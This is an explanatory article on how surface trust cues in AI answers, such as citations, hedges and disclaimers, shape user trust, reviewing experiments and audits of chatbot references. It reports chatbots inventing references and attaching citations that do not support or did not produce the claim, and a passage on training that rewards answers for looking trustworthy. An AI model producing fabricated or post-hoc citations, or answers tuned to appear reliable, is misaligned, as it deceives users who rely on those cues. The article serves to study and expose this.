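# How Surface Trust Cues in AI Answers Can Deceive

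## What is a surface trust cue, and why do people rely on it?

A surface trust cue is a visible feature of an answer, or of the interface around it, that people take as a sign that the answer is reliable without checking its content. Common cues in AI answers are citations, expressions of doubt, warnings, polished prose and displayed reasoning. Most of these AI systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, and they can produce these cues whether or not the answer is right. Engineers and communication researchers studied the same habit in pilots, plant operators and web users long before chatbots, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

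Take an everyday question: how long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge? A chatbot could present much the same answer in four ways.

| Version | On the screen | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Hard-boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge. | Nothing beyond the claim; the reader falls back on a general opinion of the chatbot |
| With citations | The same sentence, followed by links to a food safety agency and a university | The system looked this up, and competent people agree |
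| With a hedge | Hard-boiled eggs probably keep for about a week in the fridge. | The system is less sure of this claim than of others |
| With a disclaimer | The bare sentence, above a grey line: AI can make mistakes, so check important information. | The company is careful; or nothing, since the line sits under every answer |

The claim about eggs barely changes from row to row, but each row gives the reader a different apparent reason to believe it. The links are a good reason only if the linked pages contain the claim, and a reader who has not opened them does not know whether they do. A hedge, wording that marks a particular claim as uncertain, helps only if the system hedges more often where it is wrong. A disclaimer is a general warning that appears whatever the answer says, so it cannot help readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones.

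Citations also make answers easier to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point this out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, where they review research on how people handle hallucinations, or plausible but false output. Readers stop relying on the cue once they open a link and read the page, but if they only notice the links and move on, they are relying on the cue alone.

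### Trust, reliance and discrimination

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or acting on an answer. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings and reliance by observing what people do.

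People do not always rely on what they trust, or trust what they rely on. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a student with a deadline may paste in an answer that they only half believe. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly from Germany and Switzerland. One participant claimed to trust ChatGPT completely when an error would not matter and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. About a tenth of the users in the survey described adjusting in this way. The chatbot was no more reliable when errors were harmless, so perhaps only the participant's willingness to act on its answers changed, rather than their trust. An experiment in which a cue raises trust ratings therefore does not show that people accept more wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues further distinguish scepticism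 (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so explanations of how a cue affects a decision are often guesses.

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include handing a machine decisions that it should not make. In one of its examples, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Lee and See give an older example, in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. People can also rely too little on automation. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers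 and lost any benefit the controllers offered.

Counting accepted errors is not enough, because rejecting right answers is also a failure. Discrimination is the share of right answers that people accept minus the share of wrong answers that they accept. A reader who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 50 percentage points. A reader who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. If a cue raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points, people trust the answers more but are no better at telling right from wrong.

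Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the answer is. Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability, from resolution, which is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a reader gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. The reader's trust is correct on average, but it doesn't help them tell which answers to reject. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) found three rival definitions of calibrated trust in the literature. One of these is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, which they prefer to call calibrated behaviour.

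### Checking costs more than asking

To check the egg answer, a reader has to find a source, decide whether it is reliable, and read it. That takes longer than asking the chatbot did, and for a legal or medical question the reader may not know enough to do it at all. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) draws on communication research to distinguish two ways people process information. In systematic processing, people examine the content itself. In heuristic processing, they notice a cue and apply a rule of thumb to it, such as "experts agree, so it is probably true". People use rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content. Ability depends on attention and working conditions as well as knowledge, so a tired specialist can rely on the same cues as a novice.

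Survey figures suggest that people often don't check AI answers. Ryser and colleagues cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. However, the figure doesn't separate high-stakes uses from low-stakes ones, such as a list of birthday party ideas, which it is sensible not to check.

Relying on rules of thumb is not foolish in itself. Liao and Sundar call a heuristic "founded" when past experience supports it, and they think it unrealistic to expect users to do without heuristics. An author who gives references has usually read something, and people who hedge usually have a reason. Some rules are founded for one person and unfounded for another. For example, an AI prediction's agreement with one's own view is decent evidence for an expert but poor evidence for a beginner. Other rules are poor for nearly everyone,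 and Liao and Sundar give two examples: the belief that a system that explains itself must be capable, and the belief that an explanation with numbers comes from a cleverer algorithm. They also cite an earlier survey by B. J. Fogg of 2,500 people judging websites, in which participants mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. Design is weak evidence about whether a page is true, but visitors can see it at a glance.

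### The lens model

Egon Brunswik's lens model, from the 1950s, gives a general psychological account of such judgements. A person judges a property they cannot observe by relying on a set of cues, which act as the lens. Each cue correlates with the property to some degree, and the person gives each cue some weight. The judgement is accurate to the extent that these weights match the actual correlations. For example, someone might meet a talkative stranger in colourful clothes and conclude that the stranger is an extravert. Whether that is a good guess depends on how strongly talkativeness and colourful clothes correlate with extraversion.

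Schlicker and colleagues apply this to AI in what they call the trustworthiness assessment model. A system has an actual trustworthiness, relative to what a given user needs from it, and a perceived trustworthiness in that user's mind. Four things govern how closely the two agree:

- relevance: how strongly the cue goes with actual trustworthiness
- availability: whether the user can get at the cue at all
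- detection: whether the user notices it
- utilisation: whether the user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight

A failure at any one of them can spoil the judgement. Information about training data may be relevant but hidden behind a link that nobody sees. By contrast, users notice a human-like manner at once and tend to give it weight, but developers can build it into any system, however poor, so it doesn't necessarily indicate capability.

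The model concerns whole systems, but an everyday user needs to judge individual answers. Even if the documentation correctly reports 95% accuracy, the user can't tell from cues about the system whether a particular answer is among the 5% that are wrong. For single answers, relevance corresponds to cue validity, which is how much more often a cue accompanies right answers than wrong ones.

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish between accurate and justified assessments, which bears on who is to blame for a bad judgement. An assessment is accurate if it matches the facts, and justified if the user made proper use of the cues they had. A justified assessment can still be wrong if the cue that would have exposed the error was not available. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated answers can share the same fluency, confidence and coherence. When they do, telling users to read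 more critically will not help much, since the text may contain nothing that reveals the error.

Liao and Sundar put similar requirements on the designer. They call a cue warranted if the designer uses it truthfully, it reflects something about the model's real trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgements. Truthfulness alone is not enough. The grey disclaimer under the egg answer is true and concerns a real weakness of the model, but it does not lead users to well-calibrated judgements if they have stopped reading it or cannot tell which answers it applies to.

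### What a cue is worth, in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a cue should move a reader and how quickly copying destroys its value. The figures that follow are invented. Let 80% of a chatbot's answers be right, and let citations appear on 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and 72 of those carry citations; 20 are wrong and 6 of those carry citations. The chance that a cited answer is right is then

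P(right | cited) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 92%.

Only 8 of 22 answers without citations (36%) are right, so it makes sense for readers to use citations as a filter. That filter becomes less reliable if wrong answers carry citations more often and nothing else changes.

| Wrong answers with citations | Cited answers that are right | Uncited answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers, by a reader who accepts only cited ones |
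|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 36% | 6 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 18 |
| 100% | 78% | 100% | 20 |

When citations are equally common on right and wrong answers, a cited answer is right 80% of the time, the same as the reader would have expected without seeing the citations. When every wrong answer has citations, the figure drops to 78%, so a citation is slight evidence against the answer. The reader could then be certain only of answers without citations, which is the opposite of what most people would guess.

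If a reader accepts every cited answer and no others, discrimination equals cue validity. Both are 60 points in the top row (90 minus 30), zero in the middle row and minus 10 in the bottom row. The reader's habit and the chatbot's accuracy are the same in every row.

The loss is also hard to notice from experience. A reader who checked 20 cited answers would expect to find one or two errors in the top row's case and four in the middle row's, and few people check that many. The cue's value also depends on the subject. If the original citation rates hold but only half the answers on a topic are right, a cited answer is right 75% of the time instead of 92%, so someone who learned to trust citations on easy questions will trust them too much on hard ones.

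### Why cost matters

A trust cue is informative only if something keeps wrong answers from carrying it as often as right ones. Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is but can see education, which the applicant chooses and spends money, time and effort to get. Employers use education to judge likely productivity, hire on that basis, and revise their beliefs when they see how the workers perform. Spence's central condition is that education can distinguish applicants only if less productive ones must spend more money, time or effort to get it. Otherwise, everyone gets the same amount of education and employers learn nothing from it.

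His numerical example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Reaching a level *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone at or above some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else, reaching *y\** raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers won't find this worthwhile if *y\** is above 1, but the more productive workers will if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, although the education in the example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups *y*/2, everyone would reach the same threshold, and it would no longer sort them.

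Under Spence's condition, a signal is credible only if it takes more effort or money for bad senders to produce than for good ones. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) gives the example of a handwritten apology, which is a better sign of remorse than a text message because it takes more effort. But a signal can take great effort or expense and still be equally hard for good and bad senders to produce. Liao and Sundar want the AI industry to favour "expensive trustworthiness cues", such as audits, certification and thorough documentation, to guard against deception. They define expense as any investment that a creator must make to present the cue believably. An audit that unreliable systems fail meets Spence's condition, but an expensive document that any rich company can commission does not. It screens out small companies instead, a side effect that Liao and Sundar acknowledge.

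Language models have already removed the difference in effort that made at least one written signal informative. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com and measured how closely each was tailored to the job post. Before language models were widely used, an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was valuable to employers because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted completion among the workers they hired. In applications written with the platform's own AI tool, more tailoring was associated with less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market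 without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The senders in that study were people, but the same reasoning applies to AI answers. A language model needs about as little computation to attach a reference or adopt a confident tone when the claim is false as when it is true. Adding these cues to a false claim is harder only where someone has made it so, for instance with software that hides a link unless the linked page supports the sentence.

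Spence's employers find out how their workers perform, and the Freelancer.com employers stopped paying for the signal once it was worthless. Chatbot users, however, often never learn that an answer was wrong, so their beliefs about citations may not change for a long time. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) describes a parallel in nature. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes much like those of the venomous coral snake, and predators avoid both. The imitation works as long as coral snakes are common enough to make avoiding stripes worthwhile. Similarly, users of a chatbot that is mostly right have good reason to keep accepting cited answers, including the wrong ones. The padlock icon in web browsers is an earlier example of a trust cue that fraudulent sites came to display as well.

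### Accident, training and attack

Mimicry means producing a cue, intentionally or not, without the property people take it to show. In AI answers, this can happen in three ways.

The simplest way a trust cue can mislead is by accident. A model that has learned from documents full of references can produce a reference to a document that doesn't exist, just as it can state a falsehood in the same even tone as a fact. A designer may also add an explanation panel in good faith and find that users trust the system more whether its answers are right or wrong. Liao and Sundar treat such well-meant but badly designed cues as a separate problem from malicious ones.

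Training can also reward answers for looking trustworthy. Developers often adjust models according to people's ratings of their answers. If the raters judge partly by citations, structure and tone, answers with those features score well even when the content is wrong, and the adjusted model produces more such answers, even if no one intended it to.

In a deliberate attack, a person makes a false answer look reliable, for example by publishing a fake study for an AI search engine to cite. Cues from third parties can be abused in the same way. Schlicker and colleagues mention the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and contrast it with a coworker who recommends a system out of ignorance.

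Which of these cases count as deception depends on the definition. If deception requires an intention to mislead, the attack clearly qualifies and the accident does not. Training qualifies only if the developers knew what they were rewarding and released the model anyway, or if we attribute aims to the model itself. If a systematic false impression is enough, training that rewards appearance also qualifies, because it repeatedly produces the misleading cue. Similarly, a kingsnake doesn't intend to mislead, but its stripes spread because of their effect on predators. Under this broader definition, an accident qualifies if it is systematic, as when a model regularly attaches invented references to wrong answers, whether or not anyone is to blame, but a single broken link under an answer about eggs is just a mistake.

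## Do citations raise trust even when they do not support the answer?

A useless citation can mislead readers only if they trust it without opening it. Three experiments published in 2025 are relevant here, and their results seem at first to conflict. In two, citations raised people's trust in AI answers, apparently even when the links were broken or irrelevant. In the third, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had links to follow.

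### Random links under people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a simple question-and-answer website and recruited 303 people through Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants. Each participant asked ten questions of their own. The site passed each question to ChatGPT, cut the reply to three sentences, and displayed it with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

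The website added the citations after the chatbot had written its answer. For some participants, it searched Google for the answer's text and attached the top results, which Ding and colleagues call valid citations. For others, it attached results found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon could link to a page on an unrelated topic. Both groups saw only a number in brackets unless they held the mouse over it to see the web address. The valid citations were probably on the right topic, but Ding and colleagues did not check whether the pages supported the answers. They also did not compare trust in right and wrong answers, so the experiment cannot measure how well participants told the two apart.

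Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. Having any citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, similar to the difference between factual and other questions (0.37 points).

Participants rarely checked the citations. They hovered over one in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. People shown five citations were more likely to hover than people shown one (59 of 101, against 24 of 96), though the mouse is also more likely to pass over a citation by accident when there are five.

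In the abstract of the published version, Ding and colleagues write that the gain in trust held "even when the citations were random". The results in the body are less clear. In their regression, having a citation adds 0.39 points and having a random one subtracts 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points above no citations. They do not test whether this difference is distinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the number and spread of the ratings gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

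The paper directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations participants had looked at. Those answers scored 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, which is not a significant difference. This comparison is also inconclusive, since people who looked at citations gave lower ratings in general, perhaps because they looked when they already had doubts. If so, it compares people who had doubts in one group with everyone in the other.

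It is hard to explain why answers with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower on average than answers with valid ones. The two kinds of citation looked the same until someone moved the mouse over the number. If people checked only a tenth of the answers, each check would have had to lower the rating by nearly 3 points to produce that gap, and the ratings of checked answers were nowhere near that low. Participants who had looked at a random link did not trust later answers less, either. Some of the gap may come from differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones, since participants asked their own questions and had their own rating habits. The regression also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every difference, including the main effect of citations, look more certain than it is.

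The experiment's design supports the abstract's claim better than its statistics do. Participants did not look at the links in about nine in ten of the cited answers. If the bracketed numbers raised trust in those answers at all, they should have done so whether or not the linked pages were relevant, because participants could not react to pages they never looked at.

### Broken links in Google's answers

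Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, immigration, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Only what surrounded the text differed between groups. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated their willingness to share each answer with a friend.

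| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References against none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link against all links good | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Coloured highlighting of certainty against none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only uncertain statements highlighted, against certain and uncertain ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Unfavourable user feedback against favourable | −0.21 | −0.29 |
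| Description of how the system works against none | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

References raised trust only slightly, by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people between groups and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but they tested only one bad link per answer. For seven of their nine answers, they prepared a second version that differed in a single link, which was dead in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. People did not react to that one bad link, but they might trust an answer less if all its sources were invented. Still, the estimate for one bad link is fairly precise. The largest loss of trust compatible with the data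 is about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references added.

Participants showed no sign of noticing the bad links. On average, those who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made a third of a click more. They were most careful with the first answer they read, but a bad link there did not lower their trust in that answer or in later ones.

The comparison excluded two answers because Google's own references were already faulty. One, on how governments fight inflation, included measures against deflation, such as raising spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article about fighting deflation. It stayed in the separate comparison of answers with and without references, and inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust. One topic out of nine is weak evidence, and Li and Aral do not connect the faulty reference to the increase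 in trust. But this is the closest the three experiments come to the most important case, in which a citation makes a wrong answer more believable without supporting it.

Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. These groups generally trusted AI answers less than their counterparts did, so references may have persuaded people who were more sceptical to begin with, which is a problem only when the references are bad. In their discussion, Li and Aral also list people with little experience of AI among the most vulnerable, but they found no significant difference by how often people used it.

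Li and Aral also tested another surface trust cue, highlighting statements in green or orange. They told participants that green meant Google Search had found similar content, and orange that it had found conflicting content or none. Trust fell most when only the orange statements were highlighted. Li and Aral report that trust also fell when both colours were used, but if about half the highlighted answers were orange only, the averages imply that people trusted answers with both colours about as much as answers with no highlighting. Some loss of trust in the orange statements was justified, since Li and Aral had chosen claims with conflicting evidence online. But participants rated whole answers, so we cannot tell whether they doubted the right sentences.

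The social feedback was a line under the answer giving the percentage of users who had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The computer drew this percentage at random, from 65 to 95 for favourable feedback and from 5 to 35 for unfavourable. Although it was unrelated to the answer, the difference between high and low percentages affected trust more than twice as much as references did.

The system description was a short text, adapted from Google's own, explaining how AI search works and its strengths and weaknesses. It made no difference on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI and made people with less education more willing to share the answers.

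### When links helped people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people rated an answer and what they did with it. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These participants looked for sources to verify details and treated contradictions within an answer as a warning. The researchers then tested these features in the main experiment, with 308 people.

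Kim and colleagues had each participant answer eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They chose obscure questions that fewer than half of an earlier sample had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable links, or with both. The explanation gave supporting details but did not necessarily describe how Theta reached its answer.

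| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

"Accepted" means that the participant's final answer matched Theta's. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since on a yes-or-no question a person may already have held the same view. Discrimination starts below zero because most people's own guesses on these questions were wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers look more plausible than its right ones. The changes between rows are more informative than the levels.

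Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Without links, they raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 5. With links, the increases were 7 and 9 points. Links, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They widened the gap between the two by 16 points when there was no explanation, but by only about 8 when there was one, possibly because a satisfying explanation makes people less inclined to look further. Participants clicked on links slightly less often when they also had an explanation, although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

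Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, answered yes but put the country's population at 213 million out of a total of 430 million. Participants could spot this error without leaving the page, but only because the explanation contained the figures that exposed it. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference in acceptance could partly reflect the particular questions.

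### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, asked for ratings, whereas Kim and colleagues also recorded which answers people accepted. The ratings in Kim and colleagues' experiment look much like those in the other two. When links were added to wrong answers that had no explanations, participants' ratings of how well Theta had justified those answers rose from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.9 to 5.4. Yet acceptance of those wrong answers fell by 10 points. With only the ratings, a researcher might have concluded that links make wrong answers more convincing.

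The quality of the links also matters. The links under Theta's answers were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, the linked pages often contradicted it. In a closing questionnaire, 45 participants described giving a different answer from Theta's when it conflicted with the links. One wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." Random or dead links can't correct a wrong answer in this way. Kim and colleagues expect that junk links would not help and might do harm by making the answer look more trustworthy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relation across six chatbots between how often they cited sources and how often they were right.

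Above all, the effect depends on whether people open the source. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks, and the results for Theta's wrong answers were as follows:

- when participants opened at least one link, they gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time
- when they had links but opened none, 24.2%
- when they had no links, 19.5%

Participants opened a link on only a quarter of the wrong answers that included links, but those cases account for a little over half of the improvement. Part of this advantage may come from the people who chose to click being more careful or doubtful to start with. Even after opening a link, they still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, perhaps because the page did not address the question or because they skimmed it for something that agreed with Theta.

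People who opened none of the links also did slightly better than people without links, which is harder to explain. If unopened links worked only as a sign of reliability, these participants should have accepted more wrong answers. The difference is less than five points, and Kim and colleagues do not test it, but it counts against the view that unopened links always mislead.

A simple model shows how the same links could help in one setting and harm in another. Let *q* be the share of wrong answers on which people open a link. Suppose that links make people who don't open them *a* points more likely to accept a wrong answer, and people who do open them *b* points less likely. The overall change in acceptance of wrong answers is then

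(1 − *q*)*a* − *qb*,

which is zero when *q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). The results for Theta suggest a value for *b* of about 17 points, which is probably generous because careful people click more. No experiment gives a good value for *a*, so take 5 points as an invented figure. Links would then reduce overreliance only if people opened them for more than about 23% of wrong answers. At the 25% in Kim and colleagues' experiment they would help slightly, and at 1% they would add almost 5 points to acceptance of wrong answers. If *a* were only 1 point, the threshold would fall to about 6%.

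The value of *a* is missing because none of the three experiments varied both the correctness of the answer and the quality of its links while recording what people accepted. Ding and colleagues used bad links but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Aral spoiled one link at a time and measured ratings rather than acceptance. Kim and colleagues used wrong answers but good links. The evidence that citations raise trust without being opened is fairly good. It is reasonable to infer that unsupported citations make people accept more wrong answers, but these experiments did not test that directly.

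### How often people check in ordinary use

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying how they use the answers, which probably makes them more careful. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, with a researcher observing, the rate of clicking on sources was 64%, compared with 26% in their online experiment.

Even people asked to judge accuracy open few links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students held the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction with most systems was still above 4 out of 5, including some with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few to give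 a reliable rate, but the pattern matches the larger experiments.

The best figures from everyday life on how often people click cited sources come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. The data included about 69,000 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of their visits to pages that had one.

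The true figure may be somewhat higher. The researchers counted only the first three cited sources, and they collected the search pages in April, when Google may have cited different ones. On a phone, the sources may not appear at all until the user asks for more. People can also check an Overview against the ordinary search results below it, but they clicked on an ordinary result in only 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with an Overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

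Chapekis and colleagues cannot say whether the Overviews caused these differences. Google shows Overviews more often for long queries and questions, and although the differences remained after adjusting for such features, searches with Overviews may differ in other ways. A low click rate also does not necessarily show overreliance, since many everyday answers are not worth checking. But because nearly all readers of AI Overviews do not click the citations, the citations can work only as a surface trust cue for them, if they notice them at all.

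People also question answers inside the chat, far more often than they click on links in search summaries. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 real exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In about three quarters of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of those cases, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer.

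This figure is not comparable with the 1%. It leaves out everyone who read an answer and never replied, and it comes from people who had shared their conversations or agreed to their collection. The records do not show whether anyone clicked on a source, and a language model did the labelling. The figure also covers a weaker check than opening a source, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system that made the claim and gets nothing independent to compare it with.

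Chatbots often appealed to unnamed research, which works like a citation but gives users no source to check. Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, experts or reports in 31.9% of answers, but a written web address in only 1.3%. Their method of detecting such wording produced false alarms, and correcting for them lowers the ratio of appeals to addresses from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations also omit some links that users saw on screen, so the real gap is probably smaller.

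Users questioned answers more often when the answers contained a web address. Relative to accepting the answer, they were about 1.7 times as likely to ask for support and 1.9 times as likely to dispute it. The links may not be the cause, since a chatbot may be more likely to give one when the subject is contentious or the user has already asked for one. Still, the result suggests that the extra trust in cited answers measured by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral does not simply lead to fewer questions in real conversations.

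Average rates also hide large differences between people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in every answer that had any. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers they responded to. A link may help these users catch an error, but it may do nothing for the majority who never open one, or may even make them trust the answer more.

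## How often do an AI system's citations support its claims?

Few readers open the links under an AI answer, so most rely on the citations supporting its claims. Audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that how often they do varies widely between systems. In one test of search and deep-research tools, the share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 31% to 79%. Links to pages that never existed are less common, at 3 to 13% in another audit, but citations to real pages can also fail to support the claim.

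### Four ways a citation can fail

The first three examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The fourth comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024).

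| Failure | Example | What a reader who clicks will find |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK believable links to pages that had never existed | An error page |
| The link is dead or leads elsewhere | Gemini credited a Radio France programme, but its link led to a video from *The Telegraph* | An error page or the wrong page |
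| The source does not support the claim | Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited page does not | A real page, probably on the right topic |
| The source supports the claim but played no part in producing it | A model already "knows" that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a page that agrees | Exactly what the answer led them to expect |

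The failures get harder to notice further down the table. Anyone who clicks a dead link will see an error page, but finding an unsupported claim means reading the source and comparing it with the answer. When ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF what China exports, many of the figures it gave were in neither of its sources, and the journalist found it nearly impossible to work out whether those figures were true. Readers can't detect the fourth failure from the answer and its sources, because a citation looks the same whether or not the model used the page.

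### References from memory and references from search

A language model without a search engine writes references the way it writes everything else, by producing text that resembles its training data, without looking up the papers. References follow a strict format, so the model can easily combine plausible authors, a suitable journal and a recent year into a reference to a paper that nobody wrote.

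*Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (Mallett, 2025) describes a test in which researchers at Deakin University in Australia had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented, 64 were real but contained errors such as a wrong date or page number, and only 77 (44%) were both real and correct. Almost all the invented references came with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper, and 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A reader who only checked that the link opened would not have noticed that these references were invented. Mallett's summary mistakenly gives 141, the total number of real references, as the number that contained errors.

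Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant pages and gives passages from them to the model, which writes an answer with markers pointing to those passages. The model no longer has to produce sources from its training data, but its citations can still be wrong. The search index may list a page that has since disappeared. The model may attach a marker to the wrong passage or add details from its training data that the page does not contain. It may also generate a web address instead of copying one from the search results.

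Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguished some of these causes in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They tested the links in answers from ten commercial systems and looked up every dead one in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't. This method wrongly counts a real page as invented if nobody archived it.

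For four OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead link, which suggests that the models made up the addresses. For OpenAI's deep-research tool, which runs many searches and writes a long report, 65% of the dead links had once worked. This looks more like the result of a real search using an out-of-date index, although Rao and colleagues could not inspect the inner workings of either kind of system.

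### Citations added after the answer

Some systems add citations only after the answer is written, so the citations cannot show where the answer came from. In the simplest design, the model answers from memory and a program then searches for matching pages, much as Ding and colleagues' experimental website did. In another, the model reads some pages and writes an answer without citations, and a second search then finds sources to attach.

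A model that writes its citations along with the answer can produce the answer from memory and then look for a document that seems to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and influenced the model in writing it. One test is to change the relevant information in the document. If the citation is faithful, the model should then change its answer or rely on something else.

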